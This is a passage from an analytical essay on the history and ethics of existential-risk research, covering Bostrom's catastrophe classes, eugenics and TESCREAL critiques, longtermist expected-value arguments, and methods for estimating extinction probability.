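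Bostrom's membership is therefore documented, but his connection to the 1920s is less direct. In a 2005 history of transhumanism, he named Haldane, Bernal and Huxley as forerunners, but members of a movement often choose its forerunners in retrospect. The reference list of his 2002 paper is better evidence of the sources he used when he defined existential risk. None of its 104 entries is by Galton, Haldane, Bernal, Stapledon or Julian Huxley. The only Huxley listed is Julian's brother Aldous, for *Brave New World*. The list does include *The Transhumanist FAQ* and two articles from the Extropians' publications. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, formerly the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

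In 1996 Bostrom sent a racist email to the Extropians' mailing list, in which he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He published an apology in January 2023, calling the email disgusting and saying that it did not represent his views, then or now. He added that he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the term, but he left it to others to debate whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups. Many readers thought the apology inadequate. The email is a fair reason to look closely at what he wrote about heredity, though it does not show that his definition of existential risk is racist.

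### What the 2002 paper counts as a catastrophe

Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes, with names partly inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". He defined three of the four by reference to posthumanity, his term for a society of technologically enhanced people.

| Class | What happens | Some of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act | Misuse of self-copying microscopic robots; nuclear war; an engineered virus |
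| Crunch | Human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity | Collapse without recovery; a world government that stops progress; technology that proves too difficult |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but in a form that realises very little of what is possible and desirable | A single enhanced mind takes over; a repressive world regime |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything we value | Competition that eliminates whatever is unproductive; conquest by aliens |

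The enhanced mind in the third row is an "upload", a mind transferred from a brain to a computer. It could make itself smarter, use its new intelligence to improve itself again, and end up far smarter than everyone else.

Competition between such minds could also lead to a whimper. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve much faster than people. Those that spent all their resources on growth would crowd out those that spent some on play or other activities with no economic use. Bostrom thought only a single authority at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, might prevent this.

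Critics care most about the crunches. If ten billion people lived in peace, with roughly today's medicine, until the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable, Bostrom's scheme would count that as a crunch because they never became posthuman, though most people would call it a great success.

Counting this world as a catastrophe can reverse a decision. Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Suppose a new technology has a 60% chance of killing everyone and a 40% chance of leading safely to a good posthuman future, and the only alternative is a permanent ban, which would lead to the peaceful world. Under Bostrom's definition, the ban has no chance of avoiding catastrophe and the technology has a 40% chance, so maxipok favours the technology. If only extinction counted as a catastrophe, the ban would be certain to avoid it, so maxipok would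 favour the ban.

Bostrom saw this consequence. He wrote that, under his definition of existential risk, a failure to develop technological civilisation would be an existential disaster, and that without technology our chances of avoiding one would "therefore be nil". This conclusion is true by definition, so it gives no independent reason to want the technology.

He would probably reject the choice between developing the technology at once and banning it permanently. He recommended slowing dangerous technologies down and speeding up those that protect against them. He argued that states might have to use force against a country that refused to regulate nanotechnology. But he wanted these limits to last only until defences were ready. Unlike a permanent ban, such a delay would keep posthumanity possible.

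One of the crunches, "'Dysgenic' pressures", comes directly from the interwar debate. Bostrom considered whether humanity might become "less brainy but more fertile" because intellectually successful people in some places were having fewer children. He gave three reasons not to worry: IQ scores had been rising for a century, parents would soon be able to choose some of their children's genes, and natural evolution was too slow to matter before other developments overtook it. He also thought crunches in general were much less likely than bangs.

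The old eugenic fear therefore appears in Bostrom's paper but does not affect its conclusions. Still, he included it in a short list of ways humanity could lose its future, and one of his reasons for not worrying about it depends on genetic selection. This passage is the best textual evidence that the paper owes something to the eugenic tradition.

### The wording of 2013

Bostrom (2012) removed the word "posthumanity" from the four classes when he revised them in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which the journal *Global Policy* published in 2013. The new classes are human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. Their definitions refer instead to "technological maturity", the point at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest achievable.

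The new term, "technological maturity", has a weaker requirement. A civilisation is mature if it could easily and quickly develop the most advanced technologies, even if it decides not to. People could therefore reach technological maturity without enhancing themselves, though Bostrom might still call the result flawed if they wasted most of what they could have achieved.

In other ways he hardly changed his position. He still counted the peaceful world of ten billion people as a catastrophe, but now classed it as permanent stagnation. He wrote that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". A footnote gives irreversible degeneration of the human gene pool as one possible reason a collapsed civilisation might never recover. He now also counted extinction as premature only if it came before technological maturity.

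But the 2013 version also has a justification that does not require transhumanism. A civilisation with mature technology could settle other planets, support far more people and outlive the Earth. Someone who wants human beings to stay as they are could still regret losing that future.

### One ideology or several?

Harper's complaint is fairly modest. He wants the field to acknowledge its history, and he points out that the word "eugenics" never appears in the 424 pages of Moynihan's *X-risk*, although Moynihan admires Stapledon and recommends "bioenhancement". Harper calls the aim of preventing extinction laudable, and Torres's claim that Bostrom's philosophy has all the ingredients for genocide "rather hyperbolic". His request is reasonable and compatible with all of the field's claims about asteroids.

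Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru make a much larger claim. They coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* The letters stand for:

- transhumanism;
- Extropianism;
- singularitarianism, the belief that people will fairly soon create a superhuman intelligence;
- cosmism, which is close to Extropianism and looks forward to a future in space;
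- rationalism, here meaning a community around the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to improve how people reason;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism.

Gebru and Torres treat the seven as one bundle with a common origin. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, introduces their paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They argue that the values behind the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can, go back to Anglo-American eugenics, and that old prejudices about race, class and disability survive in that work.

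The groups do overlap, and Bostrom alone has belonged to or inspired several of them. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a reply to Torres, Brennan accepts that the label can help outsiders see assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share, much as "liberal democracy" would help a medieval peasant understand what Republicans and Democrats have in common. But Brennan objects that Torres writes as if anyone who believed one of the seven doctrines believed them all. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen, whom Torres and Gebru put in the same bundle, thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths it could have prevented. If the same ideology can lead to either conclusion, it does not explain why someone holds one and not the other.

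Brennan also writes that effective altruists quite often worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. This is plausible, but Brennan gives no figures.

Bell and Taillandier's history is another reason to doubt that there was ever a single ideology. Haldane and Bernal were socialists who hoped for a world government run on scientific lines. Huxley was a liberal who trusted international institutions and doubted that people would settle in space soon. Max More wanted to replace the state with private contracts. Bostrom wanted existing states and companies to coordinate better. He also thought governments should subsidise beneficial enhancements and forbid harmful ones, which sets him apart from both the Extropians and the socialist planners. Taillandier's essay *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* adds conservative visions of the posthuman to the libertarian and liberal ones.

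Bell and Taillandier do find that transhumanists of every kind expect more from changing human nature than from reforming institutions, and that they give scientific or economic elites a leading role. The first feature is unusual enough to suggest a common tradition. The second is much weaker evidence of one, since RAND and Pugwash also relied on small groups of experts.

### Did warnings become advertising?

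Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, argues that the field's warnings about technologies that would create posthumans help to promote those technologies. Otherwise, it seems odd that the field spends so much time on these warnings if it descends from people who wanted to create posthumans.

By the late 1990s, Gleiberman writes, the Extropians' wild optimism had become an embarrassment to transhumanists who wanted academics and politicians to take them seriously. In 2002 the transhumanist James Hughes advised the movement to give up its "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make the new technologies safe and available to all. Gleiberman calls the general tactic "inoculation", which means admitting a project's dangers early to protect it from criticism. In her account, someone who says that AI must be safe assumes that somebody will build it, and the public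 then debates how to build it and forgets to ask whether anyone should. She describes effective altruism as a "Trojan horse" that interests people in malaria nets and then leads them to the transhumanist programme, though she acknowledges that the movement's members hold diverse views.

Events since then fit part of this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI systems, both had founders who worried about the dangers of AI. Concern about safety may well have sped up the development of AI.

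There is less evidence that anyone planned this. Hughes's advice cannot explain why Bostrom became interested in existential risk, because Bostrom had already presented an early version of his paper in April 2001. The idea of inoculation is also hard to test, because if praising a technology and warning about it both promote it, no statement could count against the theory.

A demand to stop developing the technology would be better evidence that the field is not promoting it, and some people in the field now make one. Gleiberman quotes Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, who wrote in 2018 that never building artificial general intelligence would be a tragedy comparable to being wiped out by it. But in 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that called for a worldwide halt.

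However, someone can call for a halt to AI development and still be a transhumanist. Soares can hold both positions consistently if he thinks the halt should end once people know how to build the technology safely, just as Bostrom wanted only temporary limits on nanotechnology in 2002. The critics are right that many who want to stop AI now would not want to stop it for ever, but that does not mean the warnings are insincere.

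### Compulsion and choice

Transhumanists usually reply that eugenics was evil because it was compulsory, and that a parent who chooses an embryo with a lower risk of disease coerces no one. American states forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century, and Nazi Germany sterilised several hundred thousand and then murdered disabled people on a huge scale.

The difference matters, but it does not fully separate the two traditions. Galton mostly hoped to persuade gifted families to have more children, while the transhumanist Esfandiary called it "primitive" to leave decisions about reproduction to individuals. Under Bostrom's proposal, parents would choose, but the government would pay for some choices and forbid others, so officials would have to decide which traits were worth having. People with disabilities have good reason to care who makes that decision, even if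 nobody forces anything on them.

None of this applies to most work on existential risk. Tracking asteroids or stockpiling vaccines is meant to save whoever is alive, and can be done without deciding who should be born.

### Telling inheritance from coincidence

Shared mistakes are better evidence of influence than shared correct conclusions, which people can reach independently. Eugenicists and existential risk researchers both believe that humanity could die out, but anyone who knows that other species have gone extinct could conclude the same. A shared belief that civilisation is at risk because the wrong people have too many children would be much stronger evidence that the field took ideas from eugenics. Bostrom discussed that belief in 2002, and a trace of it remains in his 2013 writing. The critics' case would be far stronger if the belief appeared regularly in the 3,437 documents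 that Jehn and colleagues found. If it hardly appeared after Bostrom, the field would seem to have dropped it.

Letters and archives could show which of these writers had read each other's work. Bell and Taillandier have already used the Extropians' mailing list and Esfandiary's papers. The most useful discovery would be what Bostrom had read by April 2001, and whether he took the idea of a crunch from an older transhumanist or worked it out himself.

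People can fear extinction without being transhumanists, as Russell and Jonas did. Russell had some sympathy for eugenics between the wars, but he was a prominent critic of Haldane's and Bernal's technological utopias, and he came to fear extinction because of the hydrogen bomb. Jonas wanted to preserve human life as it was. But neither thought it would be a catastrophe if humans remained human. Bostrom believes it would be, and that belief is much harder to explain without his years among the transhumanists.

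Researchers could survey the field's present members to find out whether that belief still matters. They could ask whether the peaceful world of ten billion people is an existential catastrophe, and whether members would accept a permanent ban on a technology that would otherwise probably kill everyone. The answers would be most informative alongside a record of how each person came to the subject. An epidemiologist who had never read a transhumanist would have little reason to call that world a catastrophe, unless she had learned to do so from the field itself.

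## The account from a new argument about the value of the future

Many people in the field would say that a search for its ancestors misses the point, because the case for preventing extinction is an argument anyone can check. It has four premises:

1. A happy life matters as much if someone lives it in a thousand years as it does today.
2. Other things being equal, a future with more happy lives in it is better.
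3. Far more people could live in the future than are alive now.
4. What people do now can change the chance that those future lives happen.

If all four are true, the deaths of everyone alive would be only a small part of the loss from extinction, and making extinction slightly less likely could do more good than almost anything else. This argument is the core of longtermism.

### From Sidgwick to Parfit

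Sidgwick held that utilitarians should maximise total rather than average happiness, so a larger population can be better even if each person is slightly less happy. He therefore thought it would be a crime for everyone to stop having children. Beard and Torres credit him as the first to draw this conclusion.

In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the journalist Jonathan Schell separated the deaths of living people from the loss of future generations. He imagined a nuclear war that kills billions of people but leaves a few million who might one day repopulate the planet. He then imagined a substance that sterilises everyone but does no other harm, so that nobody dies early but the species dies out. Schell also wrote that although the risk of extinction might be a fraction, the stake was in human terms infinite, and a fraction of infinity is still infinity. A year later Sagan gave a finite figure,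 calculating that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years.

The best-known version is by the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he wrote that most people believe the opposite. He reasoned that the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so if its whole possible history were a day, everything so far would have taken less than a second.

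Parfit argued partly from total happiness, but he also thought people who care most about science, art or moral progress should agree with him, because extinction would end those too.

Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* credits Parfit's writing with motivating the modern existential risk movement. His writing can hardly have been enough by itself, since no field formed for eighteen years after he published it. The philosopher John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) combined the moral argument with a long discussion of how likely extinction was. Leslie defended the "doomsday argument", according to which we are probably not among the very first humans who will ever live, so humanity's future is probably shorter than we think. If he was right, there was more reason to worry about extinction but also less future to lose.

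### Astronomical waste and maxipok

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) extended the calculation to space. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10¹⁰ people, for a total of 10²³ people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He estimated that the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second if computers could run human minds.

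Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care much more about safety than about developing technology as fast as possible, even though the argument seems to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, but people today could speed up or delay the settlement of space by decades at most. If the future lasts a billion years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years, which is 1% of that time. He wrote that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians. According to the online encyclopaedia entry *astronomical waste*, writers now usually use the phrase to mean the loss if humanity never expands into space, rather than the loss from delay.

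In 2013 Bostrom gave a more cautious estimate that ignores space and computer minds. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for a billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, therefore saves a hundred million lives in expectation. He also gave an estimate of 10⁵² lives, which he assigned only a 1% chance of being right. He wrote that cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would then be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. His own figures give a result ten billion times larger than that. The error doesn't affect his argument, but a calculation that can be wrong by a factor of ten billion without changing anyone's mind is not much help in comparing policies.

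Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. It follows from these calculations if the loss in a catastrophe is so large that nothing else can outweigh it. Bostrom called it a rule of thumb at best, and limited it to people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity. He distinguished it from maximin, the rule of choosing the act whose worst possible result is least bad. Extinction is possible whatever anyone does, so under maximin we should assume that it is coming and enjoy the time left.

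Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis set out the philosophical case at length. Beard and Torres report that he considered broad ways of helping the future, such as better education and political institutions, alongside measures against particular dangers. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and *What We Owe the Future* (2022), by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, brought the argument to a general audience. By then the argument had the backing of effective altruist donors, which Parfit's version had lacked.

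### The sum for people now alive

A government could reach many of the same conclusions without thinking about the distant future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the method that American agencies already use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They consider a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. It would include new vaccines, monitoring of waste water for unfamiliar pathogens, stronger arms control and research on AI safety. They assume it would reduce the decade's risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

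The calculation goes as follows:

1. The world has fewer than nine billion people, so an average person's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9. The programme cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. The US Department of Transportation values a life at between about $7 million and $16.5 million, based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. At $7 million, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
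4. Agencies count later benefits for less. If the whole benefit comes after ten years and loses 7% of its value a year, it is worth $646 billion today.
5. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, which leaves $517 billion.

The programme passes a cost-benefit test even if the test excludes benefits to foreigners and to people not yet born. With less cautious assumptions, Shulman and Thornley find that its benefits are more than twenty times its cost.

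The result depends on their judgement that the programme would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If the reduction were 0.05 points, the benefit to living Americans would fall to about $258 billion on these cautious assumptions, less than the programme's $400 billion cost. Relying mainly on Ord's figures, they estimate the risk at about 1.85% per decade, so they are assuming that the programme would remove about a twentieth of it.

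Their case for the pandemic measures does not depend on such an estimate. One study put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year, which is more than those measures would cost.

### The sum with future generations

Suppose that one in ten of the catastrophes the programme might prevent would be existential, and that the future would otherwise contain Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives. The programme then lowers existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand. This saves a trillion lives in expectation, and the cost per life falls to 40 cents. If we count only people now alive worldwide, the programme saves about five million lives in expectation.

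The difference is clearest in how much the programme would have to reduce risk to be worth $400 billion. If only living Americans count, it has to cut the risk of catastrophe by about eight chances in ten thousand. If 10¹⁶ future lives count, at $7 million each, a cut in existential risk of six chances in a trillion is enough.

Discounting the future as governments do would prevent this result. At 2% a year, a life saved today counts about 400 million times as much as a life saved a thousand years from now. Longtermists reject discounting lives because they see no reason why someone's happiness should matter less merely because it comes later. They can still discount money, since later generations may be richer.

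Shulman and Thornley want to reduce existential risk, but they think a democratic government should not use the longtermist calculation, because it could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk. The table shows which conclusions depend on that calculation.

| Policy | Justified for people now alive? | Justified if future generations count fully? |
|---|---|---|
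| Pandemic monitoring, AI safety research, arms control | Yes | Yes |
| Refuges where a small group could survive and rebuild | Hardly, since they would save very few people | Yes |
| Moving money from nuclear war to AI and engineered pandemics | No | Probably, since nuclear war is less likely to be existential |
| Deep cuts in other spending to reduce the risk slightly further | No | Yes |

Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should pay for refuges to the extent that citizens want to help future generations. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think would pay for extensive refuges.

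They also argue that a government which followed ordinary cost-benefit analysis would remove most of the existential risk that a longtermist government could. Both governments would adopt the best measures, which leave less risk for later measures to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point of risk, but halving the other as well removes only a further quarter of a point. Such diminishing returns are plausible for measures that act on the same danger, but nobody has measured how fast the returns diminish.

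Much of what the field recommends does not depend on its most distinctive argument. Russell, for example, opposed hydrogen bombs without needing it. The argument matters most when people have to choose between preventing a very large catastrophe and preventing a less likely one that nobody would survive.

### Do people think extinction is uniquely bad?

Parfit only guessed what most people believe. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested his guess in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), using samples from Britain and the United States. They asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked those participants which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100% dead. Anyone who chose the second counted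 as finding extinction uniquely bad.

They randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the question, and repeated the experiment with 855 Americans.

| Version | British who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans who did |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
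| Survivors' descendants enjoy a long and extremely good future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about most people. The zebra case and the sterilisation case, which is close to Schell's example, suggest one reason. When participants had less cause to think about people dying, more of them thought about the end of the species, though the effect of sterilisation in the American sample was too small to rule out chance. Oxford students answered much like the other participants, at 37% on the basic question and 77% on the one about a very good future.

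The reminder roughly doubled the share of participants who agreed with Parfit, which may give longtermists some comfort. But half of the British participants and most of the Americans still disagreed after reading it. Asking participants to assume a very good future raised the share further, but nobody knows whether the future will be very good. The experiments show that people's judgements depend on what they have in mind, but cannot show which judgement is correct.

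Agreeing that extinction is bad also doesn't mean wanting to spend money on preventing it. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's highest priority. When another sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% but thought it would have to be 30% to be the top priority. Teaching people expected-value reasoning for ten to fifteen minutes did not change their priorities.

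### People who will never exist

If humanity dies out, the future people Bostrom counts will never exist, so there is no one who misses out. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that utilitarians want to make people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Such "person-affecting" views reject the second premise and hold that extinction is bad only for the people who die in it and those whose lives it spoils.

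Longtermists usually reply with a problem that Parfit made famous. Suppose a country chooses an energy policy that will make life much worse in two hundred years. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people alive in two hundred years would not have existed without it. If their lives are still worth living, the policy has harmed none of them. Most people think the policy is wrong anyway, which suggests that an act can be wrong without making any particular person worse off.

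This reply shows that the simplest person-affecting view is too simple, but it does not establish that we have a strong reason to create happy people. Someone can believe that whoever lives in the future should live well without wanting as many of them as possible. Another reply is harder to answer. Nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to create someone whose life was sure to be nothing but agony. If the misery in a possible life is a reason not to create it, it would be odd for the happiness in one to be no reason at all to create it. Ordinary opinion offers little guidance. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether a new happy person makes the world better, the average answer was close to the middle of the scale.

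The choice between these views can change which policy is right. Bostrom calculated that sudden extinction would shorten the lives of people then alive by about forty years on average, a harm he put in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. He added that technology might let some living people survive for billions of years. If so, someone who cares only about existing people has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that these people die of old age before the technology arrives. That gives them a reason to develop it quickly that the standard utilitarian lacks.

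### Tiny probabilities

In a case philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to give 10³⁰ people happy lives. You think there is one chance in 10²⁰ that he is telling the truth. The expected value of handing over the wallet is then ten billion happy lives, so anyone who maximises expected value should hand it over. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for a willingness to base decisions on such tiny chances.

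Critics can treat the case for reducing existential risk as a similar absurdity that shows expected-value reasoning has gone wrong. Beard and Torres also quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who objects that effective altruists test ideas such as kindness and responsibility against an impersonal "universal gaze", when perhaps they should test the impersonal view against those ideas.

Longtermists answer that the probabilities in their case are not tiny. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to one of their critics, quotes Beckstead's remark that it would be overconfident to think humanity very likely or very unlikely to survive for a billion years. That is fair, but the relevant probability is that a particular act makes the difference. For the programme that Shulman and Thornley describe, it is about one in a thousand, and acting on that is no more fanatical than buying fire insurance.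 For one person's donation it may be one in many billions, but the same is often true of one person's vote, and few people think that makes voting absurd. Bostrom's calculation with a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is much closer to Pascal's mugging.

One way to avoid fanaticism is to limit how good any outcome can be, so that a promise of 10³⁰ lives is worth little more than a promise of 10¹². MacAskill and colleagues point out in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that the best action today would then depend on how well things went in ancient societies or on other planets, because that would determine how close the world already is to the limit. Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have argued that every theory of how to weigh tiny chances of enormous value has some unpalatable consequence. Fanaticism is therefore a problem for almost everyone's theory, but only longtermists draw large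 practical conclusions from such calculations.

### A future that stays dangerous

In *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts the longtermists' ethics but objects to their picture of the future. Longtermists tend to believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable, and he argues that the first belief undermines the second.

Let *v* be the value of one century of human life and *r* the chance in each century that humanity dies out. If both stay constant, the expected value of the future is

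*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

With a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* but leave all later risk unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself and *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything afterwards, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The value of the cut is therefore

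*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

If every century has the same value, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving it from 20% to 10% is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%. Even removing all risk for a hundred years gains only one century, because the risk returns in the next. If each century is instead better than the last, so that the first is worth *v*, the second 2*v* and the third 3*v*, cutting a risk of *r* by a fraction *f* is worth *fv*/*r*, which is lower when the risk is higher.

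This result removes the factor of billions that came from counting the distant future. It does not affect the sum for people now alive, because a century of life for eight billion people is still an enormous good.

Longtermists can restore that factor if the danger is temporary. Sagan thought humanity was passing through a "time of perils", in which its power had outgrown its wisdom, and Ord agrees. In the full version of *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works out what this would require. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If it falls to 0.01% instead, the cut is worth 160. If the perils last for fifty centuries, the cut is worth only about a tenth of a century in either case, because humanity will almost certainly not survive them. He compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each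 day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, she should do everything she can to survive, but if it lasts for a year, she would do better to enjoy the time she has.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Ord hopes that humanity will become more prudent, patient and united, but a few countries already each contain more than 5% of the world's people. If one of them came to care about everyone instead of only its own citizens, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction, and the risk has to fall by much more than that. New technology may also bring new dangers. Thorstad leaves out the suggestion that advanced AI might end the perils by managing the other risks, which is a large omission because many longtermists rely on it.

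Defenders of the case for astronomical value also don't need to be confident that the perils will end. If there is just a 1% chance that the risk falls to one in a million per century after two dangerous centuries, that possibility alone makes a one-tenth cut in today's risk worth about 160 centuries. The reply works, but it makes their case depend on an optimistic scenario that they think unlikely, which brings back some of the worry about small probabilities.

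### Is maxipok too narrow?

MacAskill and colleagues accept that the long-term future matters enormously, but they reject maxipok. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a choice over whether to create a strong world government. The government would eliminate a 1% chance that terrorists kill everyone with biological weapons, but it would be more authoritarian and permanently lower the value of civilisation by 5%. Maxipok favours the government because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe. Yet the expected value of the future is 99% of its possible value without the government and 95% with it, so maxipok favours the worse option.

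The rule would be safe to follow if almost every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best. Bostrom has suggested that many fairly good civilisations would improve over time until they were close to ideal. MacAskill and colleagues doubt this, because an immortal dictator might learn what was good and not care, or might avoid learning it. Different groups might also settle different parts of space, with some using their share well and others badly, so the total value could be any fraction of the best possible.

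They also argue that small differences could last, because AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely and the first settlers of a star system might be able to defend it for ever. They therefore want longtermists to work on all "grand challenges", which they define as events where people's decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Examples include the rights of digital minds and the division of resources in space.

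This is a good objection to maxipok as a strict rule, though Bostrom never claimed it was one. The replacement is harder to use, because people can usually agree on whether humanity has died out, but they would need a detailed theory of the ideal society to say whether a constitution makes the future 5% worse.

### Grounds that do not depend on numbers

In *The Precipice*, Ord bases his case on the past as well as on future lives. Each generation inherits knowledge, institutions and works of art from earlier ones, and can reciprocate only by passing them on. Humanity has also done wrongs it has not yet put right, and extinction would end the chance to do so. He adds that recklessness with our own survival would be a fault of character, and that if there is no other intelligent life, our extinction would remove the only beings able to understand the universe.

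Bostrom gives similar reasons in 2013, quoting the philosopher Robert Adams, who thought we owe loyalty to the human future as a shared project that includes the search for knowledge and people's hopes for their grandchildren. These reasons can appeal to someone who sees no value in creating extra people. They also explain why the end of humanity might be especially bad even if few people would have lived afterwards. But a debt to one's ancestors does not grow a millionfold if humanity could settle a million planets, so none of these reasons gives reducing existential risk priority over everything else. Bostrom accepts that moral theories that oppose extinction may differ greatly on how much priority preventing it deserves.

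The calculation also assumes that a rational agent always chooses the act with the highest expected value, so no act is ruled out in advance. Kant, whose idea of self-government Moynihan adopts, thought that reason does rule out some acts, because a person has a dignity that no amount of other goods can replace. Suppose that killing one innocent person would lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, that saves ten million lives in expectation, so the maximiser must approve unless the killing has bad side effects, while Kant forbids it. Ord and MacAskill would also refuse to kill, because they accept moral limits, separate from the calculation, on the pursuit of good ends.

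## Can an unprecedented catastrophe be given a probability?

Calculating how much good it would do to reduce existential risk requires a probability, and nobody can find one by counting past cases, because humanity has never died out. Accounts of the field's origins disagree about how serious this problem is. Moynihan sees measuring such dangers as continuing work begun in the Enlightenment, and longtermists need figures to compare a small cut in risk with other ways of doing good. But Kahn thought that some uncertainty remains after any calculation, and Jonas wanted a rule that would make estimates unnecessary.

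Part of the difficulty is that "probability" has two common meanings. Frequentists mean how often something happens over many trials, as with dice, and there are no trials of human extinction. Bayesians mean a degree of belief, which a person should revise as evidence comes in. Beard, Rowe and Fox write in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2020) that the Bayesian meaning dominates existential risk research.

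### Humanity's record of survival

People have always lived with asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases, so the age of our species is evidence of how dangerous these are. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, turned this thought into a calculation. Suppose the risk of natural extinction is the same every year, and call it *μ*. The chance of surviving for *t* years is then

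*e*^(−*μt*)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual extinction rate *μ* were 0.000069, or about 1 in 14,000, then *μt* would be 13.8 and humanity would have had only one chance in a million of lasting this long. The team treats a rate that high as all but ruled out. Under a less strict test, which requires only a one in ten chance of lasting 200,000 years, the limit is about 1 in 87,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 870 per century. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the limit is ten times lower.

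One objection, which Torres also raised against Pinker, is that nobody observes their own extinction. Researchers call this an observer selection effect, and it could make a dangerous world look safe.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much survivorship bias could distort their limits on the extinction rate. They assumed that early humans had to pass a further step, such as inventing writing or science, before anyone could study the past. Suppose a species like ours typically dies out after a thousand years, while the step typically takes a million. A few species would still pass it, but nearly all of them would do so within their first few thousand years, because the slower ones would already be extinct. Their scientists would therefore look back on a much shorter history than ours do. In this model, even an extremely slow step raises the limits by less than a factor of two.

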